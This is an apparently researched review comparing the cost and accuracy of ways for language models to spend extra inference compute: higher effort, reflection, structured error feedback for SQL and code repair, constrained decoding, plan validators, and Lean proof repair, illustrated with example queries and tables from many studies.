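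The testing tool let the agent open the application in a browser and inspect the page. It raised the median cost by 42% at the High setting and 68% at xHigh, without improving the functional score. Most of the added cost came from rereading a conversation lengthened by screenshots and tool messages. The tool was also poorly suited to many of the faults. Of the 100 first-try faults across all 90 runs, 55 involved installing or deploying the application, and an application that won't start may have no page to inspect. A test that built and launched the application could have caught many of those faults.

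Mehta studied a single application, one person did all the functional grading, and only Opus 4.7 had both effort settings. Even so, the large reduction in corrections is some of the best evidence for spending more on the first attempt. At the opposite extreme, Qwen, a weak local model, needed so many iterations that the tokens from its two runs would have cost $41 and $179 at hosted-model rates. It also scored lowest of all the models.

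### Checking inside the first attempt

Raising the effort setting increases checking and revision as well as planning, because reasoning models do all three before they answer. *FoE* (2026) defines reflection as any unbroken stretch of a solution in which the model questions an assumption, checks a derivation or plans a revision. The agents in Mehta's experiment also built and ran their applications before handing them over, and could use any error messages to make repairs.

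It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement at xHigh came from better planning and how much from better checking. Output length doesn't help separate the two, since the median in the standard setup was 46,000 tokens at High and 45,000 at xHigh. Counting all of this work as part of the first attempt hides how much of it went into internal checks.

*First Try Matters* (2025) identified the first candidate answer in a model's reasoning and counted the tokens before and after it. On mathematics benchmarks, reflection after that point took 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Suppose a model uses 70% of its tokens to reach a candidate answer and 30% to reflect on it, and reflection raises accuracy by two points. Each additional correct answer then requires about 21 times as many tokens as reaching one candidate. That could be worthwhile for a medical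 calculation but not for a homework exercise.

The models also reflected more on easier problems than on difficult ones. On the easier problems, they reached a candidate answer early and then kept going. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a model that found the correct answer, 49, and then confirmed it repeatedly. *FoE* likewise concludes that a reasoning model's first solution tends to be its best. These findings suggest that a model could often stop earlier, but they do not contradict Mehta's, because a coding agent can use its extra effort to run the program and find a real fault.

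### Easy questions and hard ones

The best way to use extra computation depends partly on how hard the question is. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, testing PaLM 2-S*, an older Google model, on competition mathematics. They trained it to revise by showing it up to four wrong answers followed by a similar correct one. They then divided a fixed number of answers between new attempts and revisions, and used a separate scoring model to choose the best.

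With 128 answers per question, the model did best on the easiest questions when it used them all to revise one answer in sequence. On harder questions, it did best with a mixture of fresh starts and revisions. Snell and colleagues reason that a first answer to an easy question is often nearly right, while a hard question may need a different approach. When they chose the mixture according to difficulty, 64 answers could give better results than 256 independent ones.

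This fourfold saving leaves out some large uses of computation. Snell and colleagues estimated difficulty from 2,048 attempts at each question but did not include those attempts in the total. They also counted answers instead of tokens, although the model has to reread earlier answers for every revision. The trained model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so always keeping the last revision was not safe.

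They also compared generating extra answers with using a model about 14 times larger, which is another way to get a better first attempt. When total computation, including training, was equal, the smaller model with extra answers usually did better on easy and intermediate questions. The larger model usually did better on hard questions and when the developer expected the model to answer a very large number of questions.

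Later tests on reasoning models were less favourable to revision. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) prompted QwQ and R1-Distill-32b to revise their answers for up to 40 steps, and compared this with generating up to ten independent answers. For the same number of output tokens, independent answers raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer much more than revision did. Revision helped R1-Distill-32b up to about 10,000 tokens, but not beyond. These models had already checked some of their work before giving a first answer, which may have left less for revision to fix.

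The type of task also matters. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six Claude and GPT models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Splitting a fixed token budget among several attempts helped most with medical and expert-knowledge questions that the models answered without tools. It helped least when an agent worked in a persistent environment, such as a software project, probably because the agent has to relearn in each new attempt what it learned in the last.

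McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit further answers within a single attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, this raised the share solved by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and by 9.3 points when they were not. Even the smaller gain overstates the benefit, because it counts a question as solved if any submitted answer was correct. Scoring only the last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks, since models sometimes gave a correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one.

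A mistake at the very start can be especially hard to correct. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) proves this for a mathematical model in which a solution has *n* steps and reflection after each failure makes one of those steps less likely on the next attempt. If reflection keeps making steps in the second half less likely, the chance of choosing a correct first step may not improve even after 2^(*n*/2) failed attempts, or 1,024 for a 20-step solution. This is a worst case, but the slow delivery-planning program described earlier had the same problem, and a better plan at the start could have avoided it.

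## Does structured feedback make code and query repair cheaper?

Structured feedback can make repair succeed far more often, mostly because it gives the model facts it didn't have, such as which column names it may use. Presenting the same facts in a fixed format instead of a sentence makes little difference. Whether repair also gets cheaper depends on how much it costs to diagnose the error. A compiler or database can provide a diagnosis almost for free, but one that takes several extra model calls can cost more than it saves.

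### One faulty query, four kinds of feedback

Suppose someone asks which Californian county closed the most schools in the 1980s, and a model writes this database query:

```
SELECT County, COUNT(*) AS n
FROM schools
WHERE Year BETWEEN '1980-01-01' AND '1989-12-31'
GROUP BY County
ORDER BY n DESC
LIMIT 1
```

The table has no Year column, so the query won't run. The right column is ClosedDate. The query would also return the number of closures, which nobody asked for. Qu, Li and colleagues (2025) give a longer version of this example in *SHARE*, with both mistakes in it. The model could receive any of these responses:

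| Feedback | Example | What the model still has to work out | What it takes to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare rejection | This query is wrong. | What is wrong, where, and how to fix it | A verdict from a checker |
| Raw error | no such column: Year | Which column to use instead | Running the query |
| Structured record | Error: unknown column. Place: WHERE clause. Found: Year. Allowed: OpenDate, ClosedDate, LastUpdate. | Which of the three dates the question is about | A short program that looks up the table's date columns |
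| Typed edit | In the WHERE clause, replace Year with ClosedDate. | Nothing, because a program makes the change | Choosing ClosedDate, which requires understanding the question |

A typed edit still requires choosing the right column. If the model had only misspelled ClosedDate, a program could pick the nearest match. Here a model would have to choose, but it would write about 10 tokens instead of a 50-token query. The edit also protects the rest of the query from accidental changes. Estévez and colleagues proposed typed corrections for the ALeRCE astronomy database but did not test them.

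For short queries, most of the possible saving comes from giving the model less to read. Describing a large database might take 5,000 tokens. At the Opus 5.5 price without caching, reading them costs 2 cents, while writing the query costs 0.1 cents. If the record already lists the possible columns, the model might need only 300 tokens of input, which cost 0.12 cents. With caching, rereading the full description costs 0.1 cents, so shortening it saves almost nothing.

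Feedback derived from the database's error would not include the unwanted count. Once the model fixes the column, the query runs and the loop stops with the count still in place. In Qu and colleagues' example, an earlier correction method called MAGIC replaced the column but kept the count.

### Facts or format

In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) came closest to separating the effect of structure from that of extra information. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote plans of up to four commands for 50 simple text adventure games. After an invalid command, the model received one of four kinds of feedback and tried again, with at most four calls per game.

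In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The raw error showed only that the command was not allowed. The fullest feedback also listed 12 commands allowed at that point, including taking the spork from the chest, and the model's next plan succeeded.

The calls per solved game in this table include the calls spent on unsolved ones:

| Feedback after a failure | Qwen, games solved | Qwen, calls per solved game | Llama, games solved | Llama, calls per solved game |
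|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 28% | 11.7 | 16% | 22.4 |
| Record with the place and the rejected command | 36% | 8.6 | 18% | 19.3 |
| Prose with the place, the rejected command and the allowed commands | 70% | 4.2 | 58% | 5.6 |
| Record with the same facts as the prose | 72% | 3.6 | 58% | 5.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the list of allowed commands. Changing the prose into a record did not reliably raise the success rate, but it reduced the number of calls by 12% for Qwen and 7% for Llama, and total input text by 14% and 10%. The record also included a short error label that the prose lacked, so these small reductions may not be due to the format alone.

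These games suit structured feedback because the allowed commands fit in a short list that often contains the solution. A database can list its columns in the same way, but a failed test can't provide a list of possible corrections to a program. Ray and Goyal also tested Qwen on 15 HumanEval problems, and every first answer passed the single visible test. One of those answers was wrong, but no kind of feedback could help correct it because there was no failure to report.

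*Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo, 2026) reports a larger benefit from structured feedback. A recipe service rejected requests that broke unusual rules, such as a ban on coconut milk in French dishes. Adding a machine-readable suggestion to a plain-English explanation raised the success rate by 37 to 40 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Tokens per success fell to a little over half the level with the explanation alone for Haiku, and to less than half for Sonnet. GPT-4o mini showed no significant gain.

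However, only the suggestion contained the exact replacement, so the model received more information as well as more structure. In an earlier version of the experiment, plain-English explanations did about as well as structured ones. Canedo traced this to answers that had leaked into the benchmark, then removed the literal fixes from the explanations. The earlier result is consistent with Ray and Goyal's finding that prose works about as well as structured feedback when it contains the same facts.

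A precise error message also helps little if the model doesn't know how to act on it. In *Porting Declarative UI to HarmonyOS* (2026), small models converted app interfaces for Huawei's operating system. For duplicate declarations, the compiler flagged the line to delete, and one repair round removed nearly all of them. Fixing the remaining errors required knowledge of the system's interface tools. Eventually 91% of errors remained from one round to the next, and the models resubmitted identical code in half of the rounds. Allowing ten rounds instead of five fixed only 3 of 80 unfinished files in one set.

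Structured output from a compiler takes almost no effort to obtain. *Mitigating Implicit Inconsistencies in Patch Porting* (2026) sets the compiler to report errors as structured data, then converts them into plain text. It leaves out the visual markers that point to a fault on screen because they can confuse a language model.

### Hiding the faulty part

Feedback can also show the model less of its own mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models were more likely to repeat a failed tool call after seeing it and its error message. They reproduced the call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from seeing the call, and the error message did little to counter it.

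Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a method around hiding the fault, described in *Why, Where, How*. Their system, TEG, corrects database queries that run but return the wrong rows:

1. It receives the type of error, such as a wrong column or a missing condition.
2. A fixed rule selects the parts of the query to reconsider. For a wrong column, a program blanks out all the column names, including any that are correct.
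3. Another rule tells the model whether to replace, remove, insert or restructure something.
4. The model writes up to four complete queries, and TEG uses the results of running them to choose or revise one.

On queries containing one error, Qwen2.5-7B gave the right result 30.0% of the time when asked for a correction without a diagnosis, and 47.3% of the time with TEG. Other correction methods given the same error types reached at most 35.5%, so knowing the error type does not explain the whole gain. Leaving the query visible lowered TEG's accuracy to 40.9%, although this also changed some of the instructions.

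For single errors, one candidate did as well as several. Across all the queries, including those with several errors, the extra candidates helped but took much more time:

| Method | Accuracy on all queries | Model time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Correction without a diagnosis | 23.7% | 3.3 seconds |
| TEG with one candidate per step | 28.8% | 8.6 seconds |
| Full TEG | 37.0% | 42.9 seconds |

If the times are averages over all queries, moving from plain correction to TEG with one candidate added about 100 seconds of model time per additional correct query, and moving from there to the full method added about 420. The model could have made about 13 plain corrections in the 42.9 seconds that TEG used, but the study did not compare TEG with fresh attempts. Repairing only queries that fail to run takes much less computation. In Beskorovainyi's tests it raised token use by 9% to 50% for most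 models, but it can't help with the silent errors that TEG is designed for.

These results used correct error labels from the benchmark, which a real user wouldn't have. When Claude Opus 4.8 labeled the errors instead, its labels matched the benchmark's exactly on only 52.7% of the queries. But TEG's accuracy fell by at most 4.6 points with any of the Qwen models, so even imperfect labels were useful.

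Hiding the fault mattered less when Opus 4.8 also made the corrections. Given the correct labels, it fixed 72.7% of single errors using TEG and 73.6% using a version of *ErrorLLM* (2026) that adds detail about the suspected fault but leaves the query visible.

### Small models as cheap diagnosticians

SHARE reduces the cost of a diagnosis by giving the work to three small models, each with under 8 billion parameters. On the school-closure query, they would work as follows:

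1. One model turns the query into a list of steps, such as selecting the dates, grouping by county and sorting by the count.
2. Another blanks out the table and column names and fills them in again, replacing Year with ClosedDate.
3. The last compares the steps with the question and drops the unwanted count.
4. A larger model, such as GPT-4o, reads the corrected steps and rewrites the query.

On the BIRD benchmark of database questions, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.9% to 64.1% in one round. Asking GPT-4o to correct itself without help lowered it to 55.3%. The last column below divides each method's cost by the number of additional correct answers:

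| Method | Tokens per question, all models | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy | Cost per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC-Refiner, which uses the database's errors and results | 7,363 | $20.18 | 58.7% | $0.70 |
| MAGIC, which uses guidelines drawn from past mistakes | 9,983 | $37.99 | 59.5% | $1.04 |
| Multiple-Prompt, which votes among answers to varied prompts | 22,133 | $62.86 | 58.8% | $2.15 |
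| SHARE | 2,648 | $2.57 | 64.1% | $0.03 |

SHARE is cheap because GPT-4o processes only about 700 tokens, a tenth of what it processes with MAC-Refiner. The small models handle 70% of the tokens, at much lower prices.

The comparison doesn't show that structure alone improves correction, because the small models also supplied knowledge about similar databases. Qu and colleagues had trained them on thousands of correct queries from two benchmarks, including BIRD. The listed costs also appear to leave out the first draft and training. The gain was 3.7 points instead of 8.3 with Qwen-Coder-32B, which scored higher on this benchmark before correction.

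Removing the model that checks logic reduced accuracy to 57.0%, while removing the one that checks column names reduced it to 60.0%. Much of the gain therefore came from fixing mistakes that a database would never report. SHARE also revises every query, including correct ones. It spoiled 11.2% of correct queries, compared with 15.5% for MAGIC.

### More precise criticism can mean more rounds

More detailed feedback doesn't necessarily shorten a repair loop. *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (Mohr, Gandarela and colleagues, 2026) splits query writing into stages such as choosing tables, finding values and writing the final query. When a check fails, a critic identifies the stage responsible, and a program updates that stage's instructions and reruns it. This preserves the work of the other stages and can help with later questions about the same database.

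They compared three kinds of feedback using GPT-4o. Spider is another set of database questions, easier than BIRD.

| Feedback | Accuracy on BIRD | Accuracy on Spider | Average rounds on Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, with little detail | 61.0% | 90.7% | 2.3 |
| Mistaken assumptions about the question or database | 64.7% | 92.5% | 2.6 |
| Type of error and the part of the query at fault | 65.2% | 93.8% | 3.1 |

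On Spider, the most detailed feedback raised accuracy by 3.1 points over the least detailed but took 35% more rounds, or about 26 extra rounds for each additional correct answer. Mohr and colleagues suggest that detailed feedback encourages the model to keep refining its answer. They don't report token totals, and each round can involve several model calls, so token use could have risen by more or less than 35%.

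In one of their examples, an extra round achieved nothing. The task was to find the ratio of locally funded charter schools to all others in a county. The first repair corrected the denominator and produced exactly the benchmark's reference query, but the loop then ran another repair to guard against division by zero.

Further rounds also lowered the smaller models' scores. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B lost 5 to 8 points on Spider between the third and sixth rounds. Sometimes an early repair added a table or condition that didn't belong, and later rounds refined it instead of removing it.

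### Diagnosis followed by stored lessons

In *OptiLoop* (Xu, Wang and Dinh, 2026), diagnosis raised the average number of model calls per task from 3.6 to 6.7, and lessons from earlier tasks then lowered it to 4.9. The model wrote programs for supply planning, where two organisations must agree on a plan without revealing their costs. Such a program can run normally and still misrepresent its organisation, for example by changing its orders in the wrong direction when prices change.

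OptiLoop looks for these faults by running a short negotiation between the new program and a trusted one. It checks how the new program responds, inspects its code for problems such as missing costs, and gives the findings to a model. The model accepts the program, patches the code or rewrites the underlying mathematics.

Xu and colleagues tested each addition five times on each of 40 tasks. A program counted as correct if it reproduced its organisation's costs to within 0.1%.

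| Version | Correct programs | Model calls per task | Seconds per task | Repairs per task | Calls per correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 45% | 2.0 | 36 | – | 4.4 |
| With basic checks | 66% | 3.6 | 51 | – | 5.5 |
| With negotiation and diagnosis | 80% | 6.7 | 95 | 0.77 | 8.4 |
| With stored lessons as well | 93% | 4.9 | 67 | 0.31 | 5.3 |

Diagnosis alone took about 22 extra calls for each additional correct program. Those calls could be worthwhile for a program that an organisation will use for years, but the study did not test whether it would have been better to use them to generate new programs.

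The stored lessons worked mainly by improving the first draft, raising the share of tasks whose programs needed no repair from 51.5% to 80.5%. The lessons came from 40 other tasks built from similar parts, and the table leaves out both the calls used to collect them and the tokens they add to each prompt. An organisation with many similar tasks could spread the collection calls across them, but someone with a single task could not.

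The negotiation also supplied new information, so the experiment can't separate the effect of structure from the effect of that information. Of the 13 tasks still wrong after basic checks, diagnosis fixed 4 using evidence from the code alone, 5 using the negotiation alone, and 8 using both.

### When structure uses up the budget

Planning and checking can also leave too few tokens for the answer. Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, tested GPT-5.4 mini on 1,000 financial questions under 14 token limits. Each input token counted as 0.17 of an output token, to match its lower price. One system searched the documents using the original question and answered in a single call. A structured system planned its search first, then checked its answer and repaired it if the budget allowed.

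The rule-based checker tested whether the cited figures existed, whether the arithmetic matched the answer, and whether the units, company and period were right. Before every model call, including repairs, a program counted the prompt's tokens, reserved enough for the longest permitted response, and refused the call if it could exceed the question's token limit.

With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single call answered 18% of questions correctly and the structured system only 0.1%, because its planning left almost no room for an answer. At 1,500 tokens, the structured system scored 24% and the single call 20.6%. The structured system stayed 3 to 5 points ahead up to the highest limit of 42,000 tokens, where the scores were about 44% and 40%.

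The planning step most likely created this lead by improving document searches. Repair did not create it, because the system wasn't allowed any repairs until the limit reached 3,000 tokens. At 1,500, the system wrote one answer, so the checker could reject a mistake but not correct it. At limits of 8,000 and above, the system attempted repairs on 12% to 19% of questions, but its lead stayed in the same range.

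The two systems had the same token limit but didn't necessarily use the same number of tokens. The single-call system could use extra tokens only to read more documents, not to vote among several answers. Nolasque and colleagues therefore show that planning helped once it fitted within the limit, but they don't show that the full structured system was the best use of 42,000 tokens.

### Blocking errors as the model writes

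Constrained decoding prevents some errors instead of repairing them. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), a checker tests each token as the model writes TypeScript, a programming language in which variables and functions have declared types. If a token would make it impossible to finish a valid program, the model must choose another. One model began writing code to split text without specifying a separator, which Python allows but TypeScript doesn't. The checker rejected the closing bracket, and the model supplied a space as the separator.

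In tests on six open models, type constraints removed 75% of compiler errors on HumanEval and 56% on MBPP. Syntax rules alone would have removed at most 9% and 5%, because the models rarely made syntax errors. When models repaired programs that didn't compile, type constraints raised the share of correct results by an average of 37% relative to unconstrained repair. For newly written programs, the relative increase was 3.5%, since most wrong programs already compiled.

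The median writing time rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP, although the model makes no additional calls. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the model makes this kind of error. The last row below estimates the time needed to repair errors instead, assuming that each repair takes as long as a first attempt and always has the same chance of success:

| HumanEval | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B |
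|---|---|---|
| Programs that don't compile, unconstrained | 16.2% | 2.7% |
| Programs that don't compile, constrained | 6.9% | 0.3% |
| Correct programs, unconstrained | 29.1% | 79.6% |
| Correct programs, constrained | 30.2% | 81.8% |
| Extra time for constraints | 38% | 40% |
| Estimated extra time for repair instead | 48% | 3% |

For the stronger model, applying the constraints to every program would take far more time than repairing the few that fail. The checking program in the experiment was unoptimised, so a faster version could change this. The benefit of the constraints may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers applied them only when an ordinary attempt had failed to compile, so those problems got a second attempt, which might sometimes have succeeded without constraints.

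In the school-closure query, grammar rules would have allowed Year because it is a legal column name. A constraint based on the database's actual columns would have blocked Year but still allowed OpenDate, which is the wrong date, and the unwanted count.

### Does structure make the cost more predictable?

Direct tests of this are scarce, because most of these studies measured success or average cost:

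| Study | Does it separate structure from extra information? | Measure of cost | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and Goyal | Largely | Calls and words in prompts | Three for 20 games |
| Canedo | No, only the structured response contains the fix | Billed tokens | Three per task |
| Lee and colleagues | Partly, by giving rival methods the same error types | Model time | One, with randomness off |
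| Qu and colleagues | No, trained models add knowledge | Tokens and money | Five, averaged |
| Mohr and colleagues | No, detailed feedback contains more facts | Rounds | One, with randomness off where possible |
| Xu and colleagues | No, the negotiation adds evidence | Calls and time | Five, with standard deviations |
| Nolasque and colleagues | No, planning, checking and repair come together | Token limits | One per question and limit |
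| *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* | Largely, apart from the second attempt | Time | Four on HumanEval, one on MBPP |

In theory, better feedback should make the number of calls vary less between games, because each round is more likely to succeed, but a low limit on rounds can hide this effect. Ray and Goyal's totals allow a rough calculation if we assume that every unsolved game used all four calls. Qwen averaged 3.3 calls per game with the raw error and 2.6 with the full record, but the standard deviation was between 1.1 and 1.2 in both cases. Llama's standard deviation rose from 1.0 with the raw error to between 1.1 and 1.2 with the full record. The number of calls varied little with the raw error because most games failed and used all four. In a smaller test with a limit of eight calls, Qwen left 11 of 15 games unsolved with the raw error and 3 with the full record,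 so far fewer games would have reached the limit with the full record.

The variation between OptiLoop's five runs did not narrow either. The standard deviation of the average number of calls was 0.2 with basic checks, with diagnosis and with stored lessons. Each average covers 40 tasks, so this is a poor measure of how much the number of calls varies on a single task. A direct test would have to repeat each task many times with each kind of feedback, because Bai and colleagues found twofold differences between runs of the same agent on the same task.

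## Do solvers, plan validators and proof checkers change the balance?

A sound checker helps mainly by accepting or rejecting answers. When the loop can stop only on a correct answer, a model can gain a lot just by guessing again, and explaining what was wrong often adds little. Mathematical proof is the main exception. Models that read a proof checker's error messages often prove more theorems than models that start afresh on the same budget, especially after training in repair. But someone has to state the problem formally first, and the checker can't check whether that statement matches what the user meant.

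### A plan with a broken precondition

Suppose a robot arm has to put block A on block B. Both are on a table, and block C is on top of A. The arm moves one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on it. A model proposes this plan:

1. Pick up A.
2. Stack A on B.

A plan validator works through the actions in order, checks that each one is allowed, and confirms that the final arrangement meets the goal. It rejects this plan at step 1 because C is still on A. The model might receive only the verdict ("This plan is wrong") or also the unmet precondition ("Step 1 cannot run because A is not clear"). With the second message, the model can easily repair the plan by moving C to the table first.

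A solver can return a counterexample, such as an input that makes a program break one of its rules, and a proof checker can list the goals that a proof has left unproved. With any sound checker, undetected errors no longer limit a loop's success rate, so the loop can fail only by running out of rounds.

### The verdict and the explanation

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated the effect of the verdict from that of the explanation. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four tasks. The tasks were the Game of 24; graph colouring, where linked points in a network must have different colours; Blocksworld, which works like the example above; and Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same rules but replaces the action names with unrelated words such as "succumb".

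The loops ran for up to 15 rounds, with all earlier answers and feedback in the prompt. The fresh attempts used the same sound checker, but their prompts included nothing from earlier attempts.

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-criticism | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound checker, verdict only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
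| Sound checker, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound checker, every error | – | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| 15 fresh attempts | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| 25 fresh attempts | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |

GPT-4 did worse with self-criticism than with a single answer on three of the four tasks, partly because it rejected its own correct work. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings.

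When the sound checker told the model only whether its answer was correct, accuracy rose by 6 to 31 points over a single answer. Also naming the first error added another 27 points on Blocksworld, but changed accuracy by two points or less on three other tasks, which could be due to chance. One of those three, Mystery Blocksworld, has the same logic as Blocksworld but disguises the wording, so the model may have needed familiar words to use the explanation. The model also solved very few of the disguised problems to begin with, which left it fewer nearly correct plans to repair.

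The loops are probably better compared with 25 fresh attempts than with 15. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 tokens to state, a plan takes 100 and an error message takes 50. If no answer passes, 15 rounds with the full history use 30,750 input tokens and 25 fresh attempts use 25,000. At the Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, without caching, each approach costs about 15 cents. On that basis, fresh attempts were better value on every task except Blocksworld, where they scored 15 points lower than the loops.

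### Critics and solvers

Stechly and colleagues recommend LLM-Modulo, a design introduced in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). A language model proposes a plan, and external critics test it. One critic might check a trip's budget and another its dates. If the plan fails any check, the criticism goes back to the model for another attempt.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that the critics make accepted answers reliable, but that the system finds an answer only if the model proposes a good one. The travel-planning version in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) stops after ten rounds if the critics still reject the plan. Some of its critics can process only structured plans, so a language model must first translate the itinerary, which can introduce more errors.

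*Logic-LM* (2023) uses a language model only to translate a question into formal logic, and a solver works out the answer. If the solver can't run the translation, the model gets it back with the error message and examples of how to fix common mistakes. It revises the translation until the solver reports no error or the loop reaches its limit.

The solver reports no error when a translation is valid but wrong. For example, a model might translate the rule "nobody may enter without a ticket" as "everyone with a ticket may enter". The solver would then correctly deduce that Ana, who has a ticket, may enter, although the original rule leaves that open. The loop would stop in the first round with a wrong answer.

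### Repairing proofs in Lean

The best evidence on more recent models comes from Lean, a programming language that checks every step of a mathematical proof and reports an error where one fails. *Compile to Compress* (Li, Tian and Wang, 2026) gives the example of proving that 12 divides 4^(*n*+1) + 20 for every whole number *n* ≥ 0. A model tried to show by induction that the power of 4 always leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 12. But it started the induction at 4⁰, which is 1, and Lean reported that this case left a goal that was impossible to prove. The model then restarted the induction from *n* = 0, where the expression is 4 + 20 = 24, and the new proof passed.

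Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, trained models both to write complete proofs and to repair them using Lean's errors. They tested a 32-billion-parameter version on MiniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems. With up to two repairs, each draft can lead to three proofs. The table compares this with independent proofs, allowing a third more of them in each row:

| Drafts, with up to two repairs each | Most proofs possible | Problems solved | Independent proofs | Problems solved |
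|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 96 | 90.4% | 128 | 90.5% |
| 64 | 192 | 91.4% | 256 | 91.0% |
| 256 | 768 | 92.3% | 1,024 | 91.8% |
| 1,024 | 3,072 | 92.6% | 4,096 | 92.2% |

The differences are about one problem at most. Comparing by token limit instead of number of proofs favours repair a little more, because a draft and its repairs shared a limit of 40,000 tokens, while each independent proof could use 30,000. 32 drafts with repair therefore have a lower total token limit than 64 independent proofs, which solved 89.8%.

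Lin and colleagues also allowed up to five repairs per draft and a longer context. With 32 drafts, or at most 192 proofs, the model solved 92.7% of the problems, compared with 92.2% for 8,192 independent proofs. Repair used far fewer proofs, but the independent method had already reached 91.8% with 1,024, and going from there to 8,192 added only 0.4 percentage points.

### Harder theorems and equal budgets

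Repair has a clearer advantage on harder benchmarks. Li and colleagues let Goedel-Prover-V2 make 64 attempts at each problem under two methods. In the first, all the attempts were independent. In the second, a program chose at random between starting again and repairing any of the earlier failures, so only about five of the 64 attempts would be fresh. They also tested the second method after training the model further on successful repairs.

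| Benchmark | Independent proofs | Mixed with repair, same model | Mixed with repair, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | 84.4% | 84.0% | 84.4% |
| ProofNet (university textbooks) | 15.6% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| MathOlympiadBench | 14.7% | 25.6% | 30.3% |
| PutnamBench (university competition) | 32 of 660 | 46 of 660 | 63 of 660 |

The middle column shows that reading Lean's errors helped even without further training, at least for the same number of attempts. Li and colleagues compared token use for the first and last methods, with 256 attempts per PutnamBench problem. Each method used about 980 million tokens in total, but independent proofs solved 41 problems and the trained repairer solved 104.

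Repair would also have cost less money. It used 510 million input tokens and 476 million output tokens, while the independent method used 54 million and 925 million. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, as they do for Opus 5.5, repair costs about 62% as much as the independent method. The average length of the independent proofs implies a higher output total for that method, about 1.6 billion tokens, which would lower the percentage further.

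Reading errors at the time of use explains only part of this gain, since just one of the two models had extra training. More training on ordinary proofs raised the total only from 41 to 44 problems. The comparison also leaves out the compute used for training.

Other work suggests starting from many drafts. *Prover Agent* (2025) found that repairing 1 or 10 drafts did worse than continuing to write fresh proofs, even after 100 repairs. With 50 or 100 drafts, repair did better, because by then writing fresh proofs had largely stopped solving new problems. *OProver* (2026), which trains a model for repair, tested different ways to divide 256 attempts. Sixteen rounds from each of 16 drafts worked best on four benchmarks. But on PutnamBench, eight rounds from each of 32 drafts solved 11.3% of problems, compared with 10.7% for 16 rounds from each of 16 drafts.

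### How much Lean's errors add

Lean's error messages seem to help with repair more than explanations did in most of the GPT-4 tests. When Lin and colleagues removed the messages but still let the model revise its failed proofs, performance fell substantially.

A model may need training to use a checker's error messages. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) introduced errors into 1,835 proofs and gave models one chance to repair each. A general-purpose 4-billion-parameter model fixed 1.1% before training on such repairs and 27.4% afterwards, slightly more than Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which fixed 26.8%.

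Where error messages appear can also matter. Li and colleagues trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter prover to read each message beside the faulty line and another to read all the messages at the end. With one draft and one repair, the first solved 284 of 477 problems and the second solved 246. The original model solved 277 with two independent attempts, so repairing with the messages at the end did worse than starting again. The two versions were closer after less training, at 279 and 272.

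Repair can also happen before a proof is complete. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Fix, Not Just Resample*, used a small model to propose several candidates for each proof step, and a larger one to repair the candidates that Lean rejected. They tested this on 1,990 theorems:

| Candidates for each step | Repairs per rejected step | Theorems proved | Average time per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
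| 5 | 0 | 29.9% | 116 seconds |
| 5 | 1 | 33.5% | 192 seconds |
| 8 | 0 | 34.8% | 201 seconds |
| 8 | 1 | 38.7% | 367 seconds |

Moving from five to eight candidates helped more than adding a repair, for about the same average time. Deng and colleagues argue that average times are misleading because theorems that time out inflate them. When they gave each theorem the same time limit, one repair added 0.6 points to the eight-candidate version at 100 seconds and 2.8 points at 600 seconds. That test kept the number of candidates the same, so it doesn't show whether generating more than eight would have been a better use of the extra time.

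The first of three repairs produced 84% to 96% of the total gain. It worked best on small faults, fixing 14.6% of the steps that had made no progress but only 1.8% of type mismatches, which often need a different approach.

### More rounds or more thought

General-purpose models can also repair proofs without special training. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, put Claude and Gemini models in a loop with Lean, a memory of past attempts and tools for searching the web and Lean's library. Without the loop, 20 independent attempts per problem solved about 5% of a 100-problem sample from PutnamBench. With it, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 54.7% of the full benchmark, using up to 50 rounds and more reasoning per round. The memory and search tools account for some of this difference, but Requena and colleagues found that repair alone gave the largest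 gain.

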